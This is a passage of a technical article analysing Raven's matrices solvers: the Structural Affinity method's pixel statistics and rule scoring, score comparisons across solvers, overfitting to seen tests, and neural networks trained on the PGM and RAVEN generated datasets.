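In the bar example, A has three black pixels out of nine and C has four. If they were unrelated, we would expect 3 × 4 / 9, or about 1.3, to be black in both. In fact there are three, so the value is high. Shegheva and Goel don't spell out which tables they test, but the simplest reading is that they test the four counts for each pair of panels. Nine pixels are too few for a proper significance test, but the values still show the pattern:

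| Pair | A, B, C | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| First and third | 5.63 | 5.63 | 9.00 | 2.25 | 3.60 |
| Second and third | 3.21 | 3.21 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

The complete row has the structure that Shegheva and Goel draw for figure addition. The first two panels are each strongly linked to the third but only weakly to each other. With the other candidates, H is not strongly linked to the last panel.

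Candidate 4 also shows that the chi-squared test alone can't tell a copy from an opposite. Its link with G is fairly strong even though the two share no black pixels, because chi-squared is high whenever two panels overlap either much more or much less than chance would predict. The solver has to go back to the pixel counts to tell which is the case.

### Scoring the rules

The next step is to find the rule that best explains the links. Shegheva and Goel adapt an approach from *A Bayesian Model of Rule Induction in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, in which Little, Lewandowsky and Griffiths (2012) calculated how probable each rule in a given set was, based on whether it could have produced the features in the matrix. People had coded those features by hand, whereas Shegheva and Goel use the links between panels:

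P(rule | structure) ∝ P(structure | rule) × P(rule)

The first term on the right is the evidence, or how well the rule explains the links. The second is the prior, or how plausible the rule is before the solver looks at the matrix. If two rules explain the links equally well but one has twice the prior, that rule gets twice the score.

To calculate the evidence for a rule, the method takes statistics of the chi-squared values, such as how even they are, and multiplies each by a weight that depends on the rule. A statistic with a positive weight counts for the rule, one with a negative weight counts against it, and a zero weight leaves the statistic out. The method then adds up the results and rescales them. For the constancy rule, links of similar strength increase the evidence. For progression rules, evenness reduces the evidence, and links that weaken gradually increase it.

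The bar example suggests why the weights matter. Its links have strengths of 5.63, 3.21 and 0.32, which are too uneven for a constant row. But they fall in fairly regular steps, so a progression rule might score well. Whether the program chooses figure addition instead depends on the weights, the priors and the order in which it processes the links. Shegheva and Goel publish none of these, so a reader can't work out which rule it would choose.

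### Ranking the candidates

The solver found between one and four rules for each problem, most often two. Each rule comes with objective functions, which are counts that the right candidate should make as large or as small as possible. Like Fractal Ravens, the solver tries every candidate in the gap. It averages each candidate's objective scores over the inferred rules and chooses the candidate with the highest average.

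For the constancy rule, Shegheva and Goel give the example of maximising the number of pixels that are black in both panels. This can't be enough by itself, because in the bar example candidates 1 and 2 each share three black pixels with G, although only candidate 2 is a copy of it. A completely black candidate would also share three.

Their other example is a conjunction rule, under which the third panel keeps only what the first two have in common. It has three objectives:

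- maximise bbb
- minimise bwb
- minimise wbb

These raise a candidate's score for including the shared pixels and lower it for including pixels from only one of the two panels. They do not lower the score for adding black where both panels are white (wwb), so a candidate with the right figure and an unrelated extra shape would score as well as the correct answer.

Shegheva and Goel don't list the objectives for figure addition. A natural choice would be to maximise bbb, bwb and wbb and minimise wwb. If the solver added the first three counts and subtracted the fourth, the candidates in the bar example would score 4, 3, 3 and −2, so it would choose the correct one.

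### Results on Sets B to E

The table shows how many times the solver inferred each rule in each set, along with the number of problems it solved:

| Set | Constant | Progression | Addition or subtraction | Three values | Two values | Symmetry | Problems solved, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| C | 6 | 14 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| D | 7 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
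| E | 0 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |

Shegheva and Goel left out Set A because it relies on textures, and Carpenter's rules don't apply to it. For Set B, they added symmetry, which is not one of Carpenter's rules. They also compare the total of 44 with the scores of four other solvers, not all of which attempted the same sets.

The Structural Affinity method solved ten problems in Set D, where the standard version of ASTI solved only one. Because the method can group panels along diagonals, it may treat figures that change places from row to row as a constant pattern along a diagonal, much as the version of ASTI in Kunda's dissertation did. Shegheva and Goel recorded the direction of each rule but left it out of their results, so we can't confirm this.

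They also checked the inferred rules, which most work on Raven's solvers can't do because the solvers have no explicit rules to check. For Sets C to E, they took the correct rules from Georgiev's 2008 analysis of the test. For Set B, which Georgiev didn't cover, they wrote the list of correct rules themselves in advance.

Of the rules the solver inferred, 94% were on the list (precision), and it found 72% of the rules on the list (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.82. The table contains 82 inferred rules. If these scores cover all of them, about 77 were correct and the solver missed about 30 others on the list.

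High precision is easier to achieve when one rule dominates a set. In Set E, 21 of the 22 inferred rules were figure addition or subtraction, so a program that gave every problem in the set that label might have done almost as well. Even with the right label, the solver must still determine whether to add or subtract, and Shegheva and Goel do not explain how it does so. In the bar example, adding H to G gives candidate 1, but subtracting H leaves only two pixels of G's bar.

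The low recall had little effect on the answers. Shegheva and Goel conclude that the rules the solver found were usually enough to pick out the right candidate. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the solver found the whole generation rule. It would need more rules if, for example, every wrong candidate also fit the ones it had found, but many problems apparently don't require more. A score for the same solver without rule inference would show how much the rules contribute, but the paper reports only the "rule-aware agent".

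Some of the four wrong answers were copies of a panel in the matrix, which Shegheva and Goel attribute to the method's bias toward images that agree. The others were nearly right, with part of the pattern missing or wrong. Shegheva and Goel do not say how many were of each kind. They also mention a problem in which the affinity factors failed to capture the corresponding regions of the panels, and suggest that a better way of building the factors could handle larger misalignments.

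### Shuffling the pixels

An affinity factor is a sum over pixels, so the order in which the pixels are counted doesn't matter. Suppose we rearrange the pixels of every panel and candidate in the same way, so that the top left pixel of each picture moves to the same new place. Pixels that shared a position before still share one, so they add to the same counts and every affinity factor stays the same.

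After the shuffle, a person would see only speckle, but the counts, chi-squared values, rule scores and objective scores would all be the same, so the solver would choose the same candidate. The counts therefore contain no information about shape, such as whether black pixels touch, form a line or enclose a space.

This follows from the published equations, and Shegheva and Goel's description supports it. They write that the method uses no shapes, objects, spatial relations or image transformations, and that its reasoning rests "solely on the statistical interaction between pixels". ASTI would not work after the same shuffle, because it has to rotate, flip and slide pictures. Its overlays would still work, but only if it compared the panels without shifting them.

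An invented 2×2 puzzle shows what can go wrong:

```
A      B
##.    .##
#..    ..#
...    ...

C      ?
...
#..
##.

1      2
...    ..#
..#    .#.
.##    #..
```

B is A flipped left to right, and C is A flipped top to bottom. The missing panel should be the corner in candidate 1. Candidate 2 is a diagonal line.

Each candidate shares one black pixel with B, one with C and none with A. Its third black pixel falls where all the given panels are white. Every count is therefore the same for both candidates, whether the solver compares two, three or all four panels, so no choice of weights or objective functions could distinguish them.

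The puzzle is a special case of the shuffling argument. If we swap the three pixels in candidate 1 with the three in candidate 2 in every panel, A, B and C look unchanged, but the corner becomes a line. The solver's 11 correct answers in Set B suggest that the SPM seldom includes two candidates this hard to separate by counting. A test designer who knew how the method worked could easily add such pairs.

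### Progression and symmetry

Pixel counts can reveal some patterns even though they don't record shape. In the corner puzzle, A and B share one black pixel, and so do C and the correct answer. The two columns match in the same way, and the panels on each diagonal share none. A solver could recognise symmetry by looking for parallel pairs with matching counts, without flipping any panels. Shegheva and Goel don't define their symmetry rule, so this is only one way it might work.

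Progression is easier when a figure grows in one place. Suppose the first panel of a row has one black pixel out of nine, the second keeps it and adds another, and the third keeps both and adds one more. The chi-squared values are 3.94 for the first and second panels, 5.14 for the second and third, and 2.25 for the first and third. Adjacent panels are more strongly linked than the two at the ends, and the strengths fall off gradually, which is the pattern Shegheva and Goel's progression rules favour.

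If the figures change position as their number grows, they may not overlap at all. The counts still give the total black area of each panel. For the first panel, it is the sum of the four combinations that begin with b. In a row with one, two and three squares of the same size, this area rises steadily wherever the squares are. But the area can't distinguish more figures from bigger ones. Three squares of 10×10 pixels cover 300 pixels, and so does a single rectangle of 20×15.

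A rotating arrow that points to twelve o'clock, then four, then eight is harder still. Its area stays the same and each pair of panels overlaps by about the same amount, so the links are even, which favours the constancy rule.

Other work from the same laboratory at Georgia Tech suggests that a program can solve many matrix puzzles by measuring area and overlap. In *Using Human Computation to Acquire Novel Methods for Addressing Visual Analogy Problems* (2015), Joyner, Bedwell and colleagues report on 224 solvers that students wrote for 123 puzzles modelled on Raven's. The best solver answered 102 puzzles correctly with only two measurements. One compared the proportion of dark pixels in two panels, and the other compared how many dark pixels they had in the same places. However, the solver measured connected groups of dark pixels, so it used a little more information about layout than the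 Structural Affinity method does.

### What the method learns

Shegheva and Goel call the first stage of their solver "pattern learning" and write that it learns the rule "directly from the given problem". In machine learning, "learning" usually means that a program adjusts itself using examples and then applies the result to new cases. For each matrix, the Structural Affinity method chooses from a short list of rules. The researchers supplied both the rules and the objective functions for each rule, and the method doesn't carry anything over from one problem to the next.

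In 2020, Yang and colleagues classified the Structural Affinity method as a form of rule induction. But Yang and Kunda later proposed that a solver with only a few specific rules performs rule matching, and that induction requires a very large space of possible rules, which the programmer defines by specifying its building blocks. They add that the boundary is often unclear. The Structural Affinity method is much closer to matching because it has only six named rules.

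Unlike FAIRAVEN and BETTERAVEN, however, the method infers a named rule from scanned pictures without anyone describing the figures. *The Role of Symmetry in Geometric Intelligence* (Shegeva and Goel, 2021), which adapts the method to Dehaene's geometry test, goes further and says that it captures the generation rule, which "represents the abstract reasoning ability", and should not be confused with methods based on image similarity. (The spelling of the first author's name differs between the papers.)

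The 94% precision gives some support to the first part of this claim, since the solver usually identified a rule that applied. The contrast with image similarity is less convincing, because the affinity factors count matching and non-matching pixels, just as Jaccard similarity does, and the objective for constancy rewards overlap. The method mainly adds a way to decide which matches and mismatches should count, using criteria the researchers designed.

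They set the weights and chose the statistics "experimentally, based on the heuristics of the rule". They don't say which problems they used for this, and they report no test on held-out problems. If they tuned the solver on the same 48 problems, the score of 44 shows how well it can be fitted to the SPM, and it might score lower on new problems.

Joyner and colleagues withheld 40 of the 123 puzzles while students were building their solvers. The solver with two measurements got 57 of the 60 basic puzzles its author could see (95%), but only 25 of the 40 withheld ones (63%). Another solver scored 78% on both groups, so the withheld puzzles were not much harder for every solver. Joyner and colleagues suspect that the two-measurement solver's author tried so many measurements on the visible puzzles that the final choice fit those puzzles too closely. The Structural Affinity method has more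 settings than that solver, which leaves more room for this kind of overfitting.

Shegheva and Goel expect the method to extend to the APM but say the APM's harder patterns may need new objective functions. For the CPM, they would replace black and white with a larger set of colours. The tables would then grow quickly, since three panels have 8 combinations with two colours but 125 with five.

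## How the scores on the printed tests compare

Shegheva and Goel compare their score of 44 with four others: 44 for Lovett and colleagues' solver, 42 for the fractal method, 39 for the affine method and 28 for Cirillo and Ström's program. These totals cover different numbers of problems, and the fractal figure includes ties. Kunda writes that ASTI has the highest overall score of the solvers tested on the SPM, but 11 of its 50 points come from Set A, which the other solvers in that comparison did not attempt. Of the 48 problems that both attempted, Lovett and colleagues' solver solved 44 and ASTI solved 39.

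In 2021, Shegeva and Goel repeated the claim that ASTI performs about as well as earlier methods, even though it doesn't detect objects. Checking this requires comparing the solvers on the same problems.

### The same problems for every solver

Almost all the solvers attempted the 48 problems left when Set A is excluded. Cirillo and Ström's program attempted only Sets C to E, so comparing it with the others means excluding Set B as well. The brackets show 95% intervals.

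| Solver | Sets B to E, out of 48 | Sets C to E, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Affine method, averaging version (2013) | 26 (19–32) | 15 (10–21) |
| ASTI, dissertation version | 39 (33–43) | 27 (21–31) |
| ASTI+ | 45 to 48 (40–48) | 33 to 36 (28–36) |
| Fractal method, one answer per problem (2011) | 21 (15–28) | 14 (9–20) |
| Fractal Ravens, determined | 27 (20–33) | 19 (13–24) |
| Fractal Ravens, detected | 38 (32–42) | 28 (22–32) |
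| Structural Affinity | 44 (39–46) | 33 (28–35) |
| Cirillo and Ström | not attempted | 28 (22–32) |
| Lovett and Forbus (2017) | 44 (39–46) | 32 (27–34) |

The 2010 version of Lovett's solver also scored 44 on Sets B to E. ASTI+ missed three problems on the whole test, so it solved at least 45 of the 48 in those sets and at least 33 of the 36.

The intervals come from Wilson's formula for a proportion:

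( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the share of problems solved, n is the number of problems, and z is 1.96. The intervals treat the test as a random sample from a large pool of similar problems and give a plausible range for the solver's success rate on that pool, converted back into a number of problems. They do not describe variation between runs, since most of these programs would give the same answers if run again. They also do not account for designers fitting their solvers to these particular problems.

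Because the solvers faced the same problems, there is also a more direct way to compare two of them. If two solvers are equally good, a problem that only one of them solves is equally likely to go to either, like a coin toss. The published totals do not show which problems these were, but they limit the possibilities:

- **Structural Affinity (44) and the 2013 affine method (26).** Structural Affinity missed four problems, so the affine method can have been the only one to succeed on at most four. The closest possible split is 22 to 4. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about once in 1,900 tries.
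- **Cirillo and Ström (28) and the 2013 affine method (15).** The closest possible split is 21 to 8, which has a probability of 2.4%.
- **Structural Affinity (44) and the dissertation version of ASTI (39).** The most uneven possible split is 5 to 0, which has a probability of 6%.

The 2013 affine method was clearly weaker than the solvers that worked from shapes. The dissertation version nearly matched Cirillo and Ström's program, and it scored below Lovett's solver by a margin small enough to be chance. Structural Affinity and ASTI+ did as well as the best shape-based solver. The claim that object-free solvers match earlier ones is true of these later programs, at least on the SPM. On the 34 APM problems that Carpenter and colleagues used, BETTERAVEN solved 32 and the affine method solved 13, even with several runs pooled.

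The inputs also differed. Lovett's solver and Cirillo and Ström's program worked from redrawn figures, which marked out the shapes and removed the irregularities of the printed page. For example, Kunda and colleagues found that one figure in the SPM booklet looks symmetrical but is 15% longer on one side than the other.

Small differences in how a puzzle is drawn can change the result, even when the drawings are clean. Kunda and colleagues drew a 2×2 puzzle in which the top right panel could be either a quarter turn or a mirror image of the top left one. They made one copy by rotating the figure and another by reflecting it, and the two look the same to a person. The affine method gave rotation a fit of 0.884 and reflection 0.881 in the first copy, and 0.818 and 0.825 in the second. It therefore chose rotation for the first and reflection for the second, and got only one of the two copies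 right.

### The scores of 39 and 42

Shegheva and Goel's comparison table lists the affine score as 39 out of 60 and the fractal score as 42 out of 60. But in the text, they describe both as scores on the same problems as their own score of 44, which would make them scores out of 48.

The set scores in the original papers show that the text is right. Kunda's version of ASTI solved 11, 12, 10, 8 and 9 problems in Sets A to E, for a total of 50, or 39 without Set A. McGreggor and Goel report that Confident Ravens detected 12, 10, 12, 8 and 12 answers, for a total of 54, or 42 without Set A. Sets B to E contain 48 problems, so the correct percentages are 81% and 88%, whereas dividing by 60 gives 65% and 70%.

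Even out of 48, the 42 is not comparable with Structural Affinity's 44, because it includes ties.

A smaller discrepancy concerns Cirillo and Ström's APM score, which is a prediction and not a test result. McGreggor and colleagues list it as 19, including 12 points from Set II, but Cirillo and Ström estimated about 15 for that set, which would make the total about 22.

### If the fractal method had guessed

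We can estimate what Fractal Ravens would have scored on the SPM if it had guessed whenever it could not decide between answers. It had 38 determined answers and 12 more that it detected but could not separate from other candidates. Nine or ten of those 12 were ties between two or three candidates. (The printed total is nine, but the figures for the separate sets add up to ten.) A random guess is worth half a point on average in a two-way tie and a third of a point in a three-way tie. The other two or three problems had wider ties, where a guess is worth between an eighth and a quarter of a point.

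The expected total is between 41.4 and 43.5 out of 60. The same calculation gives about 30 to 32 on Sets B to E and 22 or 23 on Sets C to E. Confident Ravens detected 32 answers without a tie and 22 with one. Nearly all the ties were between two candidates, so guessing would give it a similar total of about 43.

These estimates favor the fractal method, because the 38 determined answers already combine several tie-breaking strategies. Even so, by these estimates it scores below the dissertation version of ASTI and below Cirillo and Ström's program on the problems they share.

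### What an age norm means

Papers on these solvers often convert a score into an age. The test's publishers gave it to large groups of people and recorded the percentile of each score at each age. A program has no age, so Kunda assumed that it performs at the 50th percentile and looked up the matching age. *Two Visual Strategies for Solving the Raven's Progressive Matrices Intelligence Test* (Kunda, McGreggor and Goel, 2011) placed early versions of the affine and fractal methods at the level of typical nine- to ten-year-olds.

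The age matched to a score depends on the percentile used. The standard affine method's score of 35 is at the 50th percentile for ten-year-olds, the 75th for eight-year-olds and the 25th for children aged twelve and a half. Kunda presents the ages only as a guide for readers unfamiliar with the test, and does not suggest that the program reasons like a child of that age.

ASTI's score of 50 on the SPM is average for a 17-year-old, but this age equivalent describes its performance on only that booklet. Its 35 on the CPM is at the 95th percentile for children of every age under 12, while its 18 on the APM is only at about the 15th percentile for most adults. People who are average on the SPM usually do much better than that on the APM, because both tests measure largely the same ability. ASTI's SPM score doesn't predict its APM score in the same way.

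### Equal totals with different profiles

Two of the scores already described happen to be equal:

| Solver | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine method, averaging version | 12 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 38 |
| Fractal Ravens, determined | 11 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 38 |

The affine and fractal methods both score like an average 11-year-old, according to the test norms. But the affine method is nearly perfect on the first two sets and fails almost completely on Set D, while the fractal method's scores decline gradually across the sets, as people's do.

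Under the SPM manual, a result is "inconsistent" if any set score is more than two points from the expected one. The affine method fails this check because of Set D. The dissertation version of ASTI passes it, and so does Fractal Ravens, though McGreggor and colleagues applied the check to its detected answers. Passing shows only that the solver did worse on the same sets as people do. Within each set, it could still have failed on different problems than people do, or for different reasons.

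Kunda, Soulières and colleagues (2016) point out in *Error patterns on the Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices Test* that two people can also reach the same total score by entirely different methods. Researchers often match groups by their Raven's scores before comparing them on something else, but the matched groups may still think differently.

Their earlier study, which compared weakened versions of ASTI with children, includes an example. It had 38 typically developing children and 38 autistic children, and both groups averaged 38.3 on the SPM. But on the Wechsler scales, a broader IQ test with verbal and non-verbal parts, the typically developing children averaged 106 and the autistic children 89, though some children had no Wechsler score.

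### What the wrong answers reveal

Wrong answers can separate solvers that have the same total. Kunda and colleagues sorted the SPM's 372 distractors into four types:

- **Repetition.** The candidate copies a panel next to the gap.
- **Difference.** The candidate stands out from the rest, for example because it is blank or much more complicated.
- **Wrong principle.** The candidate copies a panel elsewhere in the matrix, or combines panels by the wrong rule.
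- **Incomplete correlate.** The candidate is almost right, but has, say, the wrong texture or one element missing.

Two people classified the distractors independently. They agreed on 82% at first and on at least 95% after discussing the differences and tightening the definitions. The main difficulty was that a distractor can belong to two types. For example, a copy of the panel above the gap may also be the correct answer with one triangle missing. Of the 372 distractors, 130 overlapped in this way, and the researchers wrote priority rules to decide which type to assign.

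The typically developing and autistic children made a similar mix of errors. The weakened versions of ASTI made more repetition errors and far fewer difference errors than either group, and similar proportions of the other two types. Kunda and colleagues suggest that ASTI makes few difference errors because it builds its answer from the panels in the matrix before considering the candidates, so its prediction rarely resembles an unusual candidate. A person who looks over the candidates first may be drawn to the one that stands out.

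The statistical tests probably overstate how firm these differences are. They treat the 38 versions of ASTI as 38 separate test-takers, but all are the same program with different parts removed, so many of their errors have a common cause. The researchers also matched the groups on total score rather than on which problems they missed. Because the distractors vary from problem to problem, groups with the same score can make different types of error simply by missing different problems. For example, every distractor on the second problem in Set A is of the difference type, so anyone who misses that problem makes a difference error.

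The 2016 paper corrects for this by comparing each group with random guessing on the problems it missed. For an error of type t, the measure is

Dₜ = Σ ( gₜᵢ − gᵢ·pₜᵢ ) / Σ gᵢ

where gᵢ is the number of errors the group made on problem i, gₜᵢ is the number of those that were of type t, and pₜᵢ is the share of that problem's distractors that are of type t. Suppose a group makes ten errors on a problem and two of its five distractors are repetitions. Guessing would produce four repetition errors on average. If the group made seven, the excess is three. The formula adds up these differences over all the problems and divides by the total number of errors. A positive result means that the group favours that type of error more than chance would explain.

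The method assumes that every correct answer came from correct reasoning. Kunda and colleagues note that this is not always true, because on some problems the right answer is identical to a neighbouring panel. A solver that habitually copies panels would get those problems right, and the error analysis would not detect the copying.

### Building a solver for a test already seen

Nearly all the designers in the table had studied the SPM before they built their solvers, and that study influenced even small settings. ASTI turns each scanned pixel black or white according to a threshold, which Kunda set at 10% after looking at sample problems from the test. Kunda then tried ten thresholds between 5% and 50%, and the total score varied from 46 to 50. Low thresholds reduced the score on Set A, whose dense textures pick up noise, but raised the scores on Sets B, C and E, which contain fine line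 drawings. The best combination of thresholds would have given a total of 52.

The effect is small, which suggests that ASTI does not depend on one lucky setting, but it is about as large as some of the gaps between solvers in the table. Thresholds also explain why ASTI missed the last problem of Set A on the SPM but solved its coloured version on the CPM, and why it solved the ninth problem of Set B on the SPM but missed the coloured version.

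The choice of rules and operations could matter much more. Joyner and colleagues found a drop from 95% to 63% on withheld puzzles, and a proportional drop would take the Structural Affinity method's score from 44 to about 29. There is no evidence that its score would drop that much, but we can't rule it out because the method's designers had already seen the problems it was scored on.

With only 48 or 60 problems, setting some aside for a final test would leave very few for either development or testing. It would be better to freeze the program and run it on a different booklet, much as Kunda did with the CPM and APM. The parallel form of the SPM would be even better because it has different figures at the same level of difficulty, so a drop in the score would suggest tuning to the original problems rather than harder new ones.

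### Transfer to other kinds of test

Some of the methods have also been applied to tests where the solver has to find the odd one out. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues designed the best documented of these to study people's intuitions about geometry, including those of the Mundurukú, an indigenous group in the Amazon. Each of its 45 problems shows six pictures. Five share a geometric property, such as being a closed curve, and one does not. Guessing would solve 7.5 problems on average.

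Shegeva and Goel's adaptation of the Structural Affinity method solved 40 problems. Lovett and Forbus's shape-based program solved 39. McGreggor and Goel's fractal program found 30 answers unambiguously and another 15 ambiguously. If all 15 were two-way ties, guessing between the tied answers would bring its expected score to 37.5.

To reach 40, Shegeva and Goel had to rebuild most of their method. The geometry test varies the position, size and angle of its figures on purpose, which makes the original's position-by-position pixel counts nearly useless. The new version works as follows:

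1. It converts the black pixels of each picture into points on a graph.
2. It rotates each picture to a standard position with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the points are most spread out.
3. It measures a set of features, including the number of points, the number of separate outlines, whether one outline lies inside another, and how closely the top half mirrors the bottom.
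4. It keeps each feature on which one picture is at least two standard deviations from the average of the six.
5. Each of these features counts as a vote for the picture that differs, and the picture with the most votes is the answer. More specific features count for more in a tie.

The fourth step's cut-off of 2 standard deviations is much stricter than it sounds, because none of six values can be more than 2.24 standard deviations from their average. A picture reaches 2 only if the other five are nearly identical on that feature. Rounding the measurements removes small differences among those five, which may be why Shegeva and Goel found that it helped with noisy images.

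The results by type of problem, with the average scores of Mundurukú participants, are:

| Type of problem | Solved by the program | Mundurukú participants |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and orientation | 2 of 2 | 95% |
| Mirror-image figures, upright | 2 of 2 | 88% |
| Lines, angles and parallels | 8 of 8 | 84% |
| Geometrical figures | 9 of 9 | 79% |
| Topology, such as closed curves and holes | 4 of 4 | 76% |
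| Symmetrical figures | 3 of 3 | 67% |
| Distances and midpoints | 6 of 7 | 62% |
| Geometrical transformations | 6 of 8 | 34% |
| Mirror-image figures at random angles | 0 of 2 | 23% |

The program's five failures are all in the three types that people found hardest, but this is weak evidence that the program fails for the same reason people do. In the last type, people have to rotate the figures mentally to see which one is reversed. The program fails because its second step can turn a figure and its mirror image into the same picture.

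Shegeva and Goel designed the features around the types of problem in the test, so the score of 40 has the same weakness as the SPM scores. Only the general idea of measuring how well pictures agree carried over from one test to the other.

There is better evidence that Lovett's approach transfers between tasks. Lovett (2012) built separate programs for geometric analogies, Raven's matrices and the odd-one-out task. All three represent shapes identically and compare them in similar ways. They performed at least as well as adults, and the problems that were hard for them were also hard for people. McGreggor's fractal method also kept the same central representation when applied to Raven's matrices, a separate odd-one-out test, Dehaene's test and Miller's Analogies. *Fractal Reasoning* describes its performance as comparable to that of people, but this judgement depends on how the ambiguous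 answers are counted.

Shegheva and Goel cite a 2016 survey by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues that classifies about thirty programs that take intelligence tests, which differ widely in purpose, technique and generality. A person's Raven's score is informative because it predicts performance on other tests that the person has not prepared for. The nearest equivalent for a program would be its score on several kinds of test, with the program unchanged from one to the next. Of the solvers compared here, Lovett's and the fractal method come closest to that, while the rebuilt Structural Affinity method is more like a new program for a new test.

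## Neural networks trained on generated matrices

The designers of ASTI, the fractal method and the Structural Affinity method decided in advance what their programs could do with a picture, such as flip it, cut it into blocks or count its pixels. A neural network starts without any such operations. It turns pixels into an answer through a long series of simple calculations using numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, the network works through puzzles with known answers, and a program repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the errors.

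In 2017, Hoshen and Werman trained a network to complete simplified rows and columns of figures. *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) reports that the network learned relations such as rotation and reflection, which Kunda and colleagues had programmed into ASTI.

Networks need far more training problems than the 60 in a printed test, so researchers wrote programs to generate puzzles in bulk. A person still writes the list of rules, but it goes into the generator, and the network has to learn the rules from pixels. The puzzles used to test the network usually follow the same rules as the ones it trained on, whereas people who take Raven's test get only a few practice problems.

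### How the generators work

Barrett and colleagues, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, named their collection Procedurally Generated Matrices, or PGM. Their program makes a puzzle in four steps:

1. It picks between one and four triples. Each triple names a relation, a kind of object and an attribute.
2. It chooses values for those attributes that follow the relation along the rows or columns.
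3. It gives every other attribute either one fixed value or random values that form no pattern.
4. It draws the panels, each 80 pixels wide and 80 high.

The relations are progression, OR, XOR, AND and "consistent union", which is Carpenter's distribution of three values. The objects are shapes or lines, and the attributes are size, type, colour (a shade of grey), position and number. The triple [OR, line, type], for example, produces figure addition. Only 29 triples are possible, but PGM has 1.2 million puzzles for training and 200,000 for testing.

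RAVEN (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) is smaller than PGM but more varied. It has 70,000 puzzles, divided equally among seven layouts, such as a single figure, a 3×3 grid of figures, or one figure inside another. The generator builds each panel by choosing a layout, then its parts, then the figures in each part. It uses four rules: constant, progression, arithmetic and distribution of three values. Every attribute in every part follows one of these, so a puzzle has 6.29 rules on average, including constant rules, against 1.37 in PGM.

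Zhang and colleagues also wrote a conventional program that received the symbolic description of each panel and the list of rules, whereas the networks received only pixels. The program solved every puzzle by checking which candidate satisfied the most rules.

### From pixels to an answer

Barrett and colleagues designed a network called the Wild Relation Network, or WReN, after Mary Wild, who helped her husband John Raven develop the matrices. It tries each candidate in turn:

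1. A small convolutional network, which slides learned filters across a picture, turns each panel into a vector (a list of numbers). WReN adds a label for the panel's position in the matrix.
2. WReN takes the eight given panels and one candidate. A second network, g, receives the vectors of two panels at a time and produces a new vector that represents how they relate.
3. WReN adds up the vectors for all the pairs, and a third network, f, turns the total into a single score.
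4. It repeats this for the other seven candidates and chooses the one with the highest score.

The score of candidate k is

sₖ = f( Σ g(y, z) )

where y and z each range over the nine panels. As written, this covers 81 ordered pairs, including each panel paired with itself. Only 17 of them involve the candidate. The other 64 are the same for all eight candidates, but they give f the relations among the given panels, which it needs in order to judge whether the candidate continues them.

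During training, the scores become probabilities through the softmax formula:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

The training program then adjusts all three networks to reduce the error, which is −ln p for the correct candidate. If all eight candidates score 0, the correct one has a probability of 1/8 and the error is 2.08. If the correct one scores 2 and the others stay at 0, its probability rises to 0.51 and the error falls to 0.67. The training doesn't specify what g should measure, so g can end up measuring anything that reduces the error, even if it is unrelated to the rule behind the puzzle.

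### Early scores and later ones

The first results, as percentages of test puzzles solved, were modest:

| Network | PGM | RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 33.0 | 37.0 |
| LSTM, which takes in the panels one after another | 35.8 | 13.1 |
| ResNet, a deep network designed for photographs | 42.0 | 53.4 |
| WReN | 62.6 | 14.7 |
| Guessing | 12.5 | 12.5 |

WReN's accuracy on PGM varied widely with the type of rule. Among puzzles with a single triple, it solved 80.1% of those with rules about the number of shapes but only 26.4% of those with rules about their size. Its score on PGM rose to 78.3% on puzzles without random variation in the attributes that no rule governed.

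Barrett and colleagues then trained WReN to identify the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle as well as choose an answer. This raised its score on ordinary PGM puzzles from 62.6% to 76.9%. It chose the right answer 87.4% of the time when it identified all of these correctly, and 34.8% of the time when it did not.

Later networks soon scored higher. The network in *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks* (2020) solved 98.0% of PGM's ordinary test puzzles with an extended version of the same pairwise design. *Johnny* (Song and Yuan, 2025) reported 99.0% on PGM and 99.4% on RAVEN. Networks can now solve nearly all the puzzles in both collections when the test puzzles follow the same rules as the training puzzles.

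### How the candidates gave away the answer

Some of the progress on RAVEN came from a flaw in its candidates. To make a wrong candidate, the generator takes the correct panel and changes one attribute. Zhang and colleagues chose this method partly because it makes the wrong candidates hard to tell from the right one. But it also places the right answer at the centre of the group, as in this invented set:

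| Candidate | Shape | Size | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | square | large | black |
| 2 | triangle | large | white |
| 3 | triangle | small | black |
| 4 | circle | large | black |
| 5 | triangle | large | black |
| 6 | triangle | large | grey |
| 7 | hexagon | large | black |
| 8 | triangle | medium | black |

Five of the eight candidates are triangles, six are large and six are black. Only candidate 5 is all three, so a solver can work out without seeing the matrix that the generator must have made the others from it.

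Benny, Pekar and Wolf (2020), in *Scale-Localized Abstract Reasoning*, tested for the flaw by training a network on the candidates alone. It solved 80.2% of RAVEN. Hu and colleagues found the flaw independently, and *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022) lists their results. Without the matrix, a ResNet solved 71.9%. CoPINet, a network that contrasts the candidates with one another, solved 94.2% without the matrix, more than the 91.4% it had solved with it. The college students whom Zhang and colleagues tested averaged 84.4% with the matrix.

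WReN could not use this shortcut because it scores each candidate separately, without comparing them. This helps explain why WReN, the best early network on PGM, did so badly on RAVEN. On a repaired version of RAVEN, the gap between ResNet and WReN shrank from 39 percentage points to 16. Zhang and colleagues suggested that WReN suited figures scattered over a grid, as in PGM, better than RAVEN's other layouts, which may also be part of the reason.

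The flaw also weakens an early test of transfer between layouts. Zhang and colleagues trained a network only on puzzles with a single central figure, where it scored 51.9%, then tested it on three layouts with two figures, where it scored between 35% and 40%. They took the lower scores as a sign of weak compositional reasoning, the ability to apply familiar rules to several parts at once. But the most common attributes reveal the answer in every layout, so the network may have used the same shortcut on the new ones.

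### The repair

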